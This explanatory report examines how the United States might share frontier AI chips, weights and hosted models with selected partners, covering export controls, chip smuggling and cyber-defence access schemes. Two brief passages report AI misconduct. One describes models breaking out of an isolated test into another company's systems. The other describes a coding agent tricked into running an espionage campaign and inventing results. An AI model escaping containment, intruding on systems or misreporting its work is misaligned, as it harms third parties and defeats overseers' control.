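# Sharing frontier AI with chosen partners as a national strategy

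## Background: what frontier AI consists of and how access to it can be controlled

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model consists of weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers learned in training, and the software that runs them. It needs compute, which means specialised chips in large data centres. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, so those two countries are the producer states. Most other countries are dependent states, which get frontier AI mainly from foreign companies.

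A government whose country produces frontier AI can let the technology spread to anyone who wants it, keep it at home, or share it with partners it selects. Since 2025 the United States has tried several versions of selective sharing. The amount of control the supplier keeps varies greatly depending on whether it shares chips, a copy of a model or a login to a model.

### What a government can share or withhold

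| What the partner receives | What it can then do | Can the supplier take it back? | Who physically holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train and run any model its engineers can build or download | No, but later shipments can stop | The buyer |
| A data centre on its own soil | Run large AI workloads under local law | In part: new chips, software and cloud services can stop | The host country has the site, the operator runs the machines |
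| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model without the developer | No | Everyone who has a copy |
| Hosted access | Send the model questions and tasks, within the provider's limits | Yes, within hours | The provider |
| Pre-release access for testing | Probe a model and prepare defences before others get it | Yes, but the tester keeps what it learned | Usually the developer |
| Technical know-how | Build comparable systems, given enough compute | No | The people who learned it |

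A government that exports chips keeps a legal claim on them. American items stay under American export rules however often they change hands, according to 2015 guidance on re-exports from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most export controls. Enforcing the claim is harder. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. The power to withhold future shipments gives a government more leverage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a buyer who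 matches the leader today and then gets no new chips would have about a sixteenth of the leader's performance three years later.

A data centre abroad divides control between the host and its suppliers. The host government decides how the systems are set up and which rules govern their use, but the chips, models and cloud software usually remain American, according to *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Companies in countries barred from buying the chips can rent them over the internet from data centres in countries where the chips can be sold. Chinese customers could reportedly rent 670,000 H100-equivalents this way, which would add about 60 percent to China's advanced compute, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).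 On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) issued an interim final rule meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Weights are a very large computer file. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that whoever has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, retrain it for harmful purposes or study it in order to build a competitor. When a company publishes weights, every download is a complete copy that works without any connection to the developer. The developer cannot switch these copies off, and they will go on working even if it deletes its own file or changes the licence terms. Tech Policy Press notes that nobody can practically contain weights once they are public. Hardware does limit who can use them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot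 released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. A developer could instead give weights to a single partner under contract, but a theft from that partner would have much the same effect as publication.

With hosted access, the weights stay with the provider. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes, the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. The provider can therefore refuse a request, suspend an account or close the service. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdrew its two newest models for all users in June 2026, within hours of a Commerce Department order about foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was back worldwide by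 1 July. Withdrawal does not undo past use, because customers keep the code and answers they already have. A rival can also train its own model on a hosted model's answers to enormous numbers of questions, a technique known as distillation, which transfers some capability without access to the weights.

Testers get access before customers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. Participation is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, access to major new models before and after release.

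Know-how is the hardest of the six to withhold, because people take it with them when they move and publish it in papers. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, which it classed as a munition. But academics published the methods, programmers shared the code, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) draws a parallel with AI researchers, who can take what they know to whichever country offers the best pay and the most compute.

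### How concentrated supply is

Writers on the subject often say that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the compute that frontier AI needs. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects, opens with this figure and cites a June 2025 note by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (a GPU cluster is a large group of linked AI chips) and China had 15 percent, which together make about 90 percent. These shares come from a dataset of about 500 systems that Pilz and colleagues compiled from company announcements and other public sources. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative.

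The estimate measures where the machines are located. As Pilz and colleagues caution, many of them serve customers elsewhere through the cloud, so their location does not show who uses them. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries "control" about 90 percent, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Ownership is a better guide to control, and it is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to another estimate from Epoch AI.

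In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The combined 82 percent is lower than the older figure, but this isn't evidence that compute has become less concentrated, because the new estimate counts chips by where they went and the older one measures the performance of known clusters.

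The United States has a large lead in AI chips over China, the other producer state. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both states can offer or refuse other countries access to their models. The United States can do the same with chips, but China has little compute to spare.

Dependent states that build their own data centres mostly use American parts. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. The index concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. The United States also relies on other countries for chips and chipmaking equipment.

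### Export control in plain words

An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before transferring goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign places or persons. The most relevant rules here are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces under a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act. They mainly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

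A company that ships a controlled AI server from Texas to a buyer in Malaysia is exporting it. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner," which includes sending a controlled file abroad. If the buyer sends the server on to China, that is a re-export. If the buyer sells it to another Malaysian firm or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Each step can require its own permission. The regulations also cover some foreign-made goods, if they contain more than a set share of controlled American content or derive from certain American technology.

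Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS sorts controlled items into numbered categories, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Some transactions qualify for a standing exception, which lets the exporter proceed without applying for a licence if it meets the conditions. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule that created the category, and by mid-2026 BIS was still not enforcing it. BIS can also impose a licence requirement without changing the list, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. The requirement covers specified exports by that company and takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

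Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule applies to any "release" of the technology, which under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* includes a visual inspection that reveals the technology or a conversation about it. An employer may therefore need a licence before an engineer on a temporary visa can study controlled chip designs in a Californian laboratory. BIS explains in its answers to common questions that the employer needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the engineer's home country would require one. BIS exempts permanent residents and certain protected persons. The rule strongly affects AI companies because foreign nationals make up a substantial part of their technical staff.

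It is much less clear whether a person abroad who queries a hosted model has received an export. BIS has long interpreted its powers as excluding cloud services. Harvard Law Review finds it a considerable stretch to call a model's answer a release of the model's technology, but considers staff working directly with the weights a more straightforward case. The answers themselves may still be controlled, because export law covers technical information regardless of what produced it. Just Security reported that when the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four American developers, every model produced information in at least one category of weapons that would probably count as controlled defence data. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

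The division of labour among American agencies is less tidy in practice than on paper. Formally, the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and some military items, the State Department licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers sanctions-based controls, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review licence applications received by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. But according to the press release for the November 2026 rule on remote computing, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Yet another group, which includes the National Security Agency and the national cyber director, received responsibility for the pre-release testing scheme.

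Congress determines how far these powers extend. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. IAPS interprets the House bill as broad enough to cover hosted AI models. The Senate bill would cover only the rental of basic computing infrastructure.

### Why finding software flaws made access a security question

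All large programs contain mistakes, and some let intruders in. A model that can find these flaws by reading code helps both the program's owner, who can repair them, and an attacker, who can exploit them first. For years this was a minor worry, because criminals and spies used language models mainly for help with phishing messages, translation and research.

That changed in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check its output by hand because it invented results. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models had gone in eighteen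 months from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt, though none had finished it. By July, in tests by British and American government evaluators, the strongest closed models were completing a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six or seven attempts out of ten, a job that would take a human expert about twenty hours. The evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Anthropic also reported that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

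The attacks that investigators had documented were more ordinary. They exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, all of which an organisation can fix without AI. AI also helped defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and engineers repaired it before attackers could exploit it.

Because the same skill serves both attackers and defenders, it matters who gets a new model first and how long they have it before everyone else. Executive Order 14409 reflects this by using cyber capability as its test for which models the government asks to examine before release. However, if another government's decision keeps a capable model from a dependent state's defenders, the state's attackers may still have one.

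## What selective sharing is, and what it is not

Selective sharing means giving named or vetted partners access to a technology on continuing conditions while withholding it from others. An arrangement has to meet four conditions to count:

- Exclusion: the sharer can keep others out.
- Selection: recipients must pass some test before they get access.
- Continuing conditions: recipients still owe something after access begins.
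- Withdrawal: the sharer can later reduce or end the access.

Shevlane (2022) worked out much of the reasoning behind these conditions in *Structured Access*, though for AI companies rather than governments. The paper compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Selective sharing depends on excluding others, so it cannot apply to anything already public. Exclusion is also fragile when a supplier hands over a file, because any recipient could leak it. Publishing most of a system is not a workable compromise. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about its offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot produced nothing unless users found substitute code online, which gave them the complete system.

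Under selective sharing, a country or company has no access until somebody grants it. The definition excludes selling to anyone who wants to buy, and waiting lists that admit customers in order of application. The test for access may be a published rule or one official's judgement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from RUSI, a British defence think tank, asks who sets the tiers of access, whether they publish their criteria and what a refused applicant can do about it. A scheme still counts as selective sharing if its test is bad or the answers to all these questions are poor.

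Gifts and one-off sales do not meet the requirement of continuing conditions, since the buyer's duties end with payment. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, surveyed the American debate and collected examples of what the United States might ask of countries that want its chips or model weights. They include reporting AI incidents, guarding weights against theft, checking who rents space in new data centres and keeping a register of where chips are. Some are unrelated to AI, such as votes at the United Nations or military basing rights.

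Requiring that a supplier be able to withdraw access excludes transfers that nobody can reverse, such as teaching a partner's engineers how to train a model. The degree of control varies, since a provider can cut off a login far more completely than an exporter can cut off a buyer who already has chips. Shevlane argues for keeping this power because developers are bad at forecasting a technology's effects, and those effects change as other technologies appear and more people try to misuse it. The power to withdraw access also helps enforce the continuing conditions, since a supplier without it needs some other penalty when a partner breaks the terms.

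### How it differs from the alternatives

| Arrangement | Who can get the technology | Who decides | What recipients owe | Can the supplier undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sharing | Those who pass the sharer's test | The sharer, by rule or case by case | Continuing duties, such as security, reporting or limits on use | Yes, at least in part |
| Open diffusion | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Each user, once the developer has published | Nothing, or licence terms that are hard to enforce | No |
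| General denial | Nobody abroad | The producer state's government | Nothing | There is nothing to undo, and the government can start sharing later |
| Ordinary sale with a short list of banned countries | Any paying customer outside those countries | The seller, within the law | The price and the usual terms of service | Services yes, delivered goods no |
| Joint development | The members that build it | The members together | Money, data, staff or compute | Hardly, because a member that leaves keeps what it learned |

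Writers use the word "diffusion" for opposite arrangements, which causes some confusion. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* describes one possible world in which diffusion is rapid and competitive, and another in which it is selective and depends on who controls the infrastructure. Only the rapid kind, in which nobody controls access, is open diffusion. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 rule on chips and model weights that has since been abandoned, was largely a scheme for selecting recipients.

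A single law can also combine several of these arrangements. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the framework allowed exports of advanced chips to a small group of allies, let other countries obtain permission under certain conditions, and kept strict controls on China and other states under American arms embargoes. Each row of the table therefore describes how a supplier treats a particular recipient, and a government may use three or four of these arrangements at once.

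Carnegie divides American opinion into strategies of control, leverage and diffusion. Control and leverage both count as selective sharing. Supporters of control would share the technology only with a small group of close allies, while supporters of leverage would deal with many more countries and bargain for something from each. They disagree about how hard the test for access should be and what it is for.

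Joint development differs from selective sharing because the members own the result together, so no single member is sharing it with the others. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" pool specialised data, computing infrastructure and the early stages of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is harder to classify. It includes a partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States, that would begin with a pilot project and increase investment in stages. If the United States could exclude another member on its own authority, the project would be selective sharing, even with a joint budget.

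### Three meanings of "trusted"

Official documents on AI often mention trusted partners but seldom explain what the partners are trusted to do. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies and the government would together "select trusted partners" for early access to certain models. The order does not define the term and says only that the access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. "Trusted partner" can express at least three different judgements.

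One is that the technology is unlikely to leak from the partner through theft, smuggling or resale. The Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) refers to the benefits of AI models in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions." Thomson Reuters, in *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*, likewise equates the framework's trusted partners with countries deemed low risk. The evidence for this is mostly technical: building security, staff vetting, customs records and network defences. Even some companies that build frontier AI might not meet this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that security levels vary across the industry and may not stop sophisticated attackers, although there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

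Trust can also mean that the partner's foreign policy aligns with the sharer's. The small club that Carnegie describes would certainly include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea. It would leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, because they are less aligned with American interests and have closer ties to American adversaries and more transactional foreign policies. Most of these reasons would still apply even if the four countries had perfect records on preventing smuggling.

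Sometimes a "trusted" partner is just one that is useful to the sharer. The State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Officials presented it as a way to unite countries that are home to the world's most advanced technology companies, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its aim as a coalition of "trusted partners" to compete with China. In this sense, a country can count as trusted because it has a chip factory, a mineral deposit, spare electricity or a large investment fund.

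Some rules join these meanings with "or". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* summarises the 2025 framework as allowing for transactions that carry a low risk of diversion or otherwise advance American security or foreign policy interests. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for developers on giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers have, is more careful to separate them. It rates each defender on whether it can use a powerful tool securely and, separately, on how much its work matters to society. A rural hospital, for example, may matter a great deal but be unable to use the tool securely.

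Hypothetical countries show how a potential partner can rate well on one of the three judgements and poorly on another. A treaty ally whose soldiers have fought beside the sharer's for decades would side with the sharer in any crisis, but if its ministries still run unpatched software, a competent intelligence service could probably copy any weights it held. A rich trading state with well-guarded data centres and strict customs inspections would not leak anything by accident, but if its settled policy is to buy weapons from both Washington and Beijing, its government might one day decide to help the other side. A country with the only factory for a chemical that chipmakers need could have poor security and be unfriendly, and officials would still have a reason to invite it. A small, loyal, well-defended democracy with little money and no chip industry could wait years for an invitation.

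The remedies also differ. An ally with weak security can hire guards and replace its old computers, and the sharer can send inspectors to check, but inspections will not make a non-aligned government aligned. If the sharer does not tell a country which test it failed, the country may spend money on the wrong problem or mistake a complaint about its customs service for a judgement on the relationship. An industry source told Carnegie that country-by-country limits on chips could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much the United States trusts each state. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the "trusted partners" formula from the June 2026 summit of leading industrial democracies as a similar ranking. One ally might receive broad access, another limited access, and a third none despite belonging to the Western camp.

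### Testing the definition on hard cases

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights under a licence that forbids military use and bars residents of certain countries. The licence imposes continuing conditions, at least on paper. But there is no exclusion or selection, because anyone can download the file without applying. The company also cannot withdraw access, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can make sure all the copies receive safety updates. Large companies with lawyers will probably respect the licence, but armies and criminals can ignore it, so this is open diffusion with legal terms attached. The 2025 framework drew a similar boundary. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, its controls did not cover open-weight models and initially applied only to closed models trained with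 at least 10^26 computing operations.

Giving a model's weights to one allied government is harder to classify. The supplier has chosen its partner, and others are excluded for as long as the ally keeps the file secure. The ally can also agree to continuing conditions, but the supplier would struggle to check whether it keeps them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that the American government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated classified networks with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. An ally with a private copy would be nearly as independent, except for the conditions it had agreed to.

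The supplier cannot withdraw that copy. It can demand deletion but has no good way to confirm it. A long-running programme of updates would still be a weak form of selective sharing, because the supplier could refuse to send the next version, but a single handover would effectively be a gift, even under a contract. A tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights might change this, though engineers still have to design and build it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists such a module among the ten most important projects that its panel of experts identified.

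A hosted model on sale everywhere except in a few embargoed states meets three of the conditions, because the provider keeps control of every account. It fails the selection condition, because anyone with a means of payment and an address outside those states can buy access. This is ordinary commerce, as are most AI subscriptions. But the same model can be on general sale for most purposes and selectively shared for one, for example if the provider turns on advanced hacking features only after checking a customer's identity, employer and reasons.

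American chip sales to China are the strangest of these cases. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications to export the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case and subject to security conditions, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By July more Chinese buyers had licences but had received almost no chips, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in one quarter and announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China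 AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

The sales met the criteria of exclusion and selection because buyers needed approval. The tariff created no obligations after delivery, so only the security conditions made the arrangement more than a taxed sale. The sales also met the withdrawal criterion for future shipments, although it was the seller that ended them, without giving a reason. They therefore weakly qualify as selective sharing with a rival, which the definition allows because it describes how access works and does not require friendly relations. Washington did not regard China as aligned or as safe from military diversion, but the sales were useful insofar as they brought in a 25 percent cut.

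Companies chose who received their models well before governments took an interest. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with selected partners, as RUSI recounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the best-known academic proposals for graded access also leave the decision to the developer. Such a scheme can meet all four conditions and count as selective sharing by a company, but it becomes part of a national strategy only when the state has a say in who gets access.

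That change can happen gradually. In June 2026 one developer released new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who the partners were, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have gone further and accepted a government right to approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Once officials can reject a customer, the state is choosing who gets access, even if the company still signs the contracts.

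## The argument for sharing only with chosen partners

The case for selective sharing has four premises:

1. Some frontier capabilities would do serious harm in hostile hands.
2. A lead in time over rivals is worth protecting.
3. A government can supply partners without the capability reaching rivals.
4. Sharing with partners returns more than keeping everything at home.

If either of the first two is false, a government has little reason to exclude anyone. If the third is false, sharing with partners means sharing with rivals after a delay. If the fourth is false, the government may as well keep the technology at home.

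### Harm in hostile hands

The best evidence comes from software security. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. One of the flaws the model found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine.

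In July 2026 attackers could not get the same capability from a model that anyone could download. British and American evaluators tested whether models could turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best closed models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 cases, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in none. On the 32-step simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

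Sceptics reply that attackers rarely need such skill. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that basic security failings explain most successful intrusions. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited only two. But the figure would also be low if defenders had found the flaws first and attackers had no comparable tool, so it does not settle the question. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the danger is more attacks rather than more sophisticated ones. Attacks used to need skilled people at most stages, which limited their number, and AI could remove that limit.

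Models can also cause harm without hostile users. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated test, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. Choosing partners carefully reduces this risk only if the conditions of access also cover containment.

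### How a head start becomes patched systems

The same skill helps defenders, so a developer can let them use a model before attackers have anything like it. *Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this differential access. It proposes that developers promote low-risk tools to everyone, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and limits on features, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. The guide opposes shutting defenders out completely, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open one. Defenders without similar tools would then be increasingly exposed.

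One of the guide's example schemes is a small group of "keystone" defenders, whose software many other organisations depend on. Anthropic built something close to this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. Anthropic also used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures for these projects show how many suspected flaws got through each step towards a repair:

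| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model reports a suspected flaw | 6,202, by the model's own rating |
| Security experts check it | 1,752 checked, of which 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed |
| Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | 530, including some unchecked reports that maintainers had asked for |
| Maintainers write and publish a patch | 75 |
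| Users install the patch | Not counted |

Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and partly because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

The first explanation was much weaker by November. Anthropic's public ledger then listed 37,966 findings of all severities and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck. In the eight weeks before that update, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. The ledger clearly omits some fixes, since VulnCheck's own count of published flaws is twice as high. False alarms also take up maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

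By a rough calculation, patching lags far behind discovery. Anthropic expected its scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws even if the model found nothing more. VulnCheck's 442 published flaws come to about 63 a month. Even if all 442 were serious and maintainers had fixed every one, clearing 3,900 at that rate would take more than five years. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. In that time, maintainers would fix about 500 of the 3,900, or one in eight.

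A patch also protects nobody until users install it. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86 to 97 percent of unfixed serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. These percentages overstate how slow firms usually are, because flaws they fix quickly drop out of the count. But the data still show that many known flaws stay open for months.

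If the head start ends before defenders finish patching, attackers get a tool that can find the known flaws that remain. Others already seem to be finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger (flaws that someone else had also reported) rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and an attacker who found the same flaws would not have reported them.

Organisations with access to a model patch flaws much faster when they also own the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their repairing their own software. This gives some support to R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new*, which argues that other strategies are better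 than restricting the best tools to certain tiers of user. Restricted access is compatible with those strategies, though. A head start is most useful to partners that can repair what they find, so a sharer should test for that ability before granting access.

### Whether a lead in time is worth protecting

A lead gives a government time to regulate well. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that officials had spent a year discussing the AI diffusion framework, which dealt only with the international side of the problem. Rules for frontier models are hard to write, and some will be mistakes that slow domestic companies down. A country far ahead of its rivals can make those mistakes without losing its lead, while one level with them has to improvise. McGuire thought the abrupt order that took Anthropic's models offline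 in June 2026 was an example of this.

This argument assumes there is a lead to protect. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will have comparable cyber models in slightly under a year, if it does not have them already. Administrative delay can also use up a short lead. If the lead is eight months, the 30 days of government testing that Executive Order 14409 allows would take up about an eighth of it before the first outside partner had access.

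Protecting a lead also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour managed access, accept that it delays useful products and makes developers' claims harder to verify. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures without releasing the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. McGuire worries that the spending that produces the lead could fall if investors came to believe that the government would block each new model. Only three American companies compete at the frontier, and cloud companies are spending about $700 billion on infrastructure because they expect to sell better models.

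Supporters can answer that a few months are still valuable if defenders use them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a lockdown during an epidemic, which is useful if somebody is making a vaccine in the meantime. By this standard, Glasswing has done poorly in open-source software but considerably better with partners that repaired their own code.

### Chips diverted through third countries

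Whether a government can serve partners without supplying rivals is partly a question of fact, and chip smuggling provides the most evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

One estimate starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists uncover between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

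The other estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000. After it adjusted for chips that bypass these sellers, its median estimate was 700,000.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips are not necessarily in China, and Epoch AI notes that most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

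Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips in a partial search of three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Using several kinds of evidence, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also used much of the CNAS method for its black-market calculation, so all three could share the same mistakes.

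Customs records are a separate source of evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries can also record the same trade differently for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, documented only 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The evidence that chips leak through third countries is strong, but any estimate of the amount could be off by a factor of several.

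The controls still have some effect even if many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, and they can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. China would probably have bought many more chips if it could have done so legally and cheaply. But the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, which is enough to support serious competition at the frontier.

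### Rented compute and foreign subsidiaries

For years, American rules generally allowed customers to rent advanced chips abroad unless they were on a sanctions list or used the chips for a forbidden purpose. Chinese firms used data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train models, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million sold between 2022 and 2025, then subtracts those sold to China or to companies that do not offer cloud services, and those set aside for American frontier developers. The 670,000 mentioned earlier that Chinese customers could reportedly rent would be only about 7 percent of this supply, so checking the biggest customers might miss much of the Chinese use.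 Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented compute, so the rented chips would be in addition to the smuggled ones. A cloud company can close a customer's account, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

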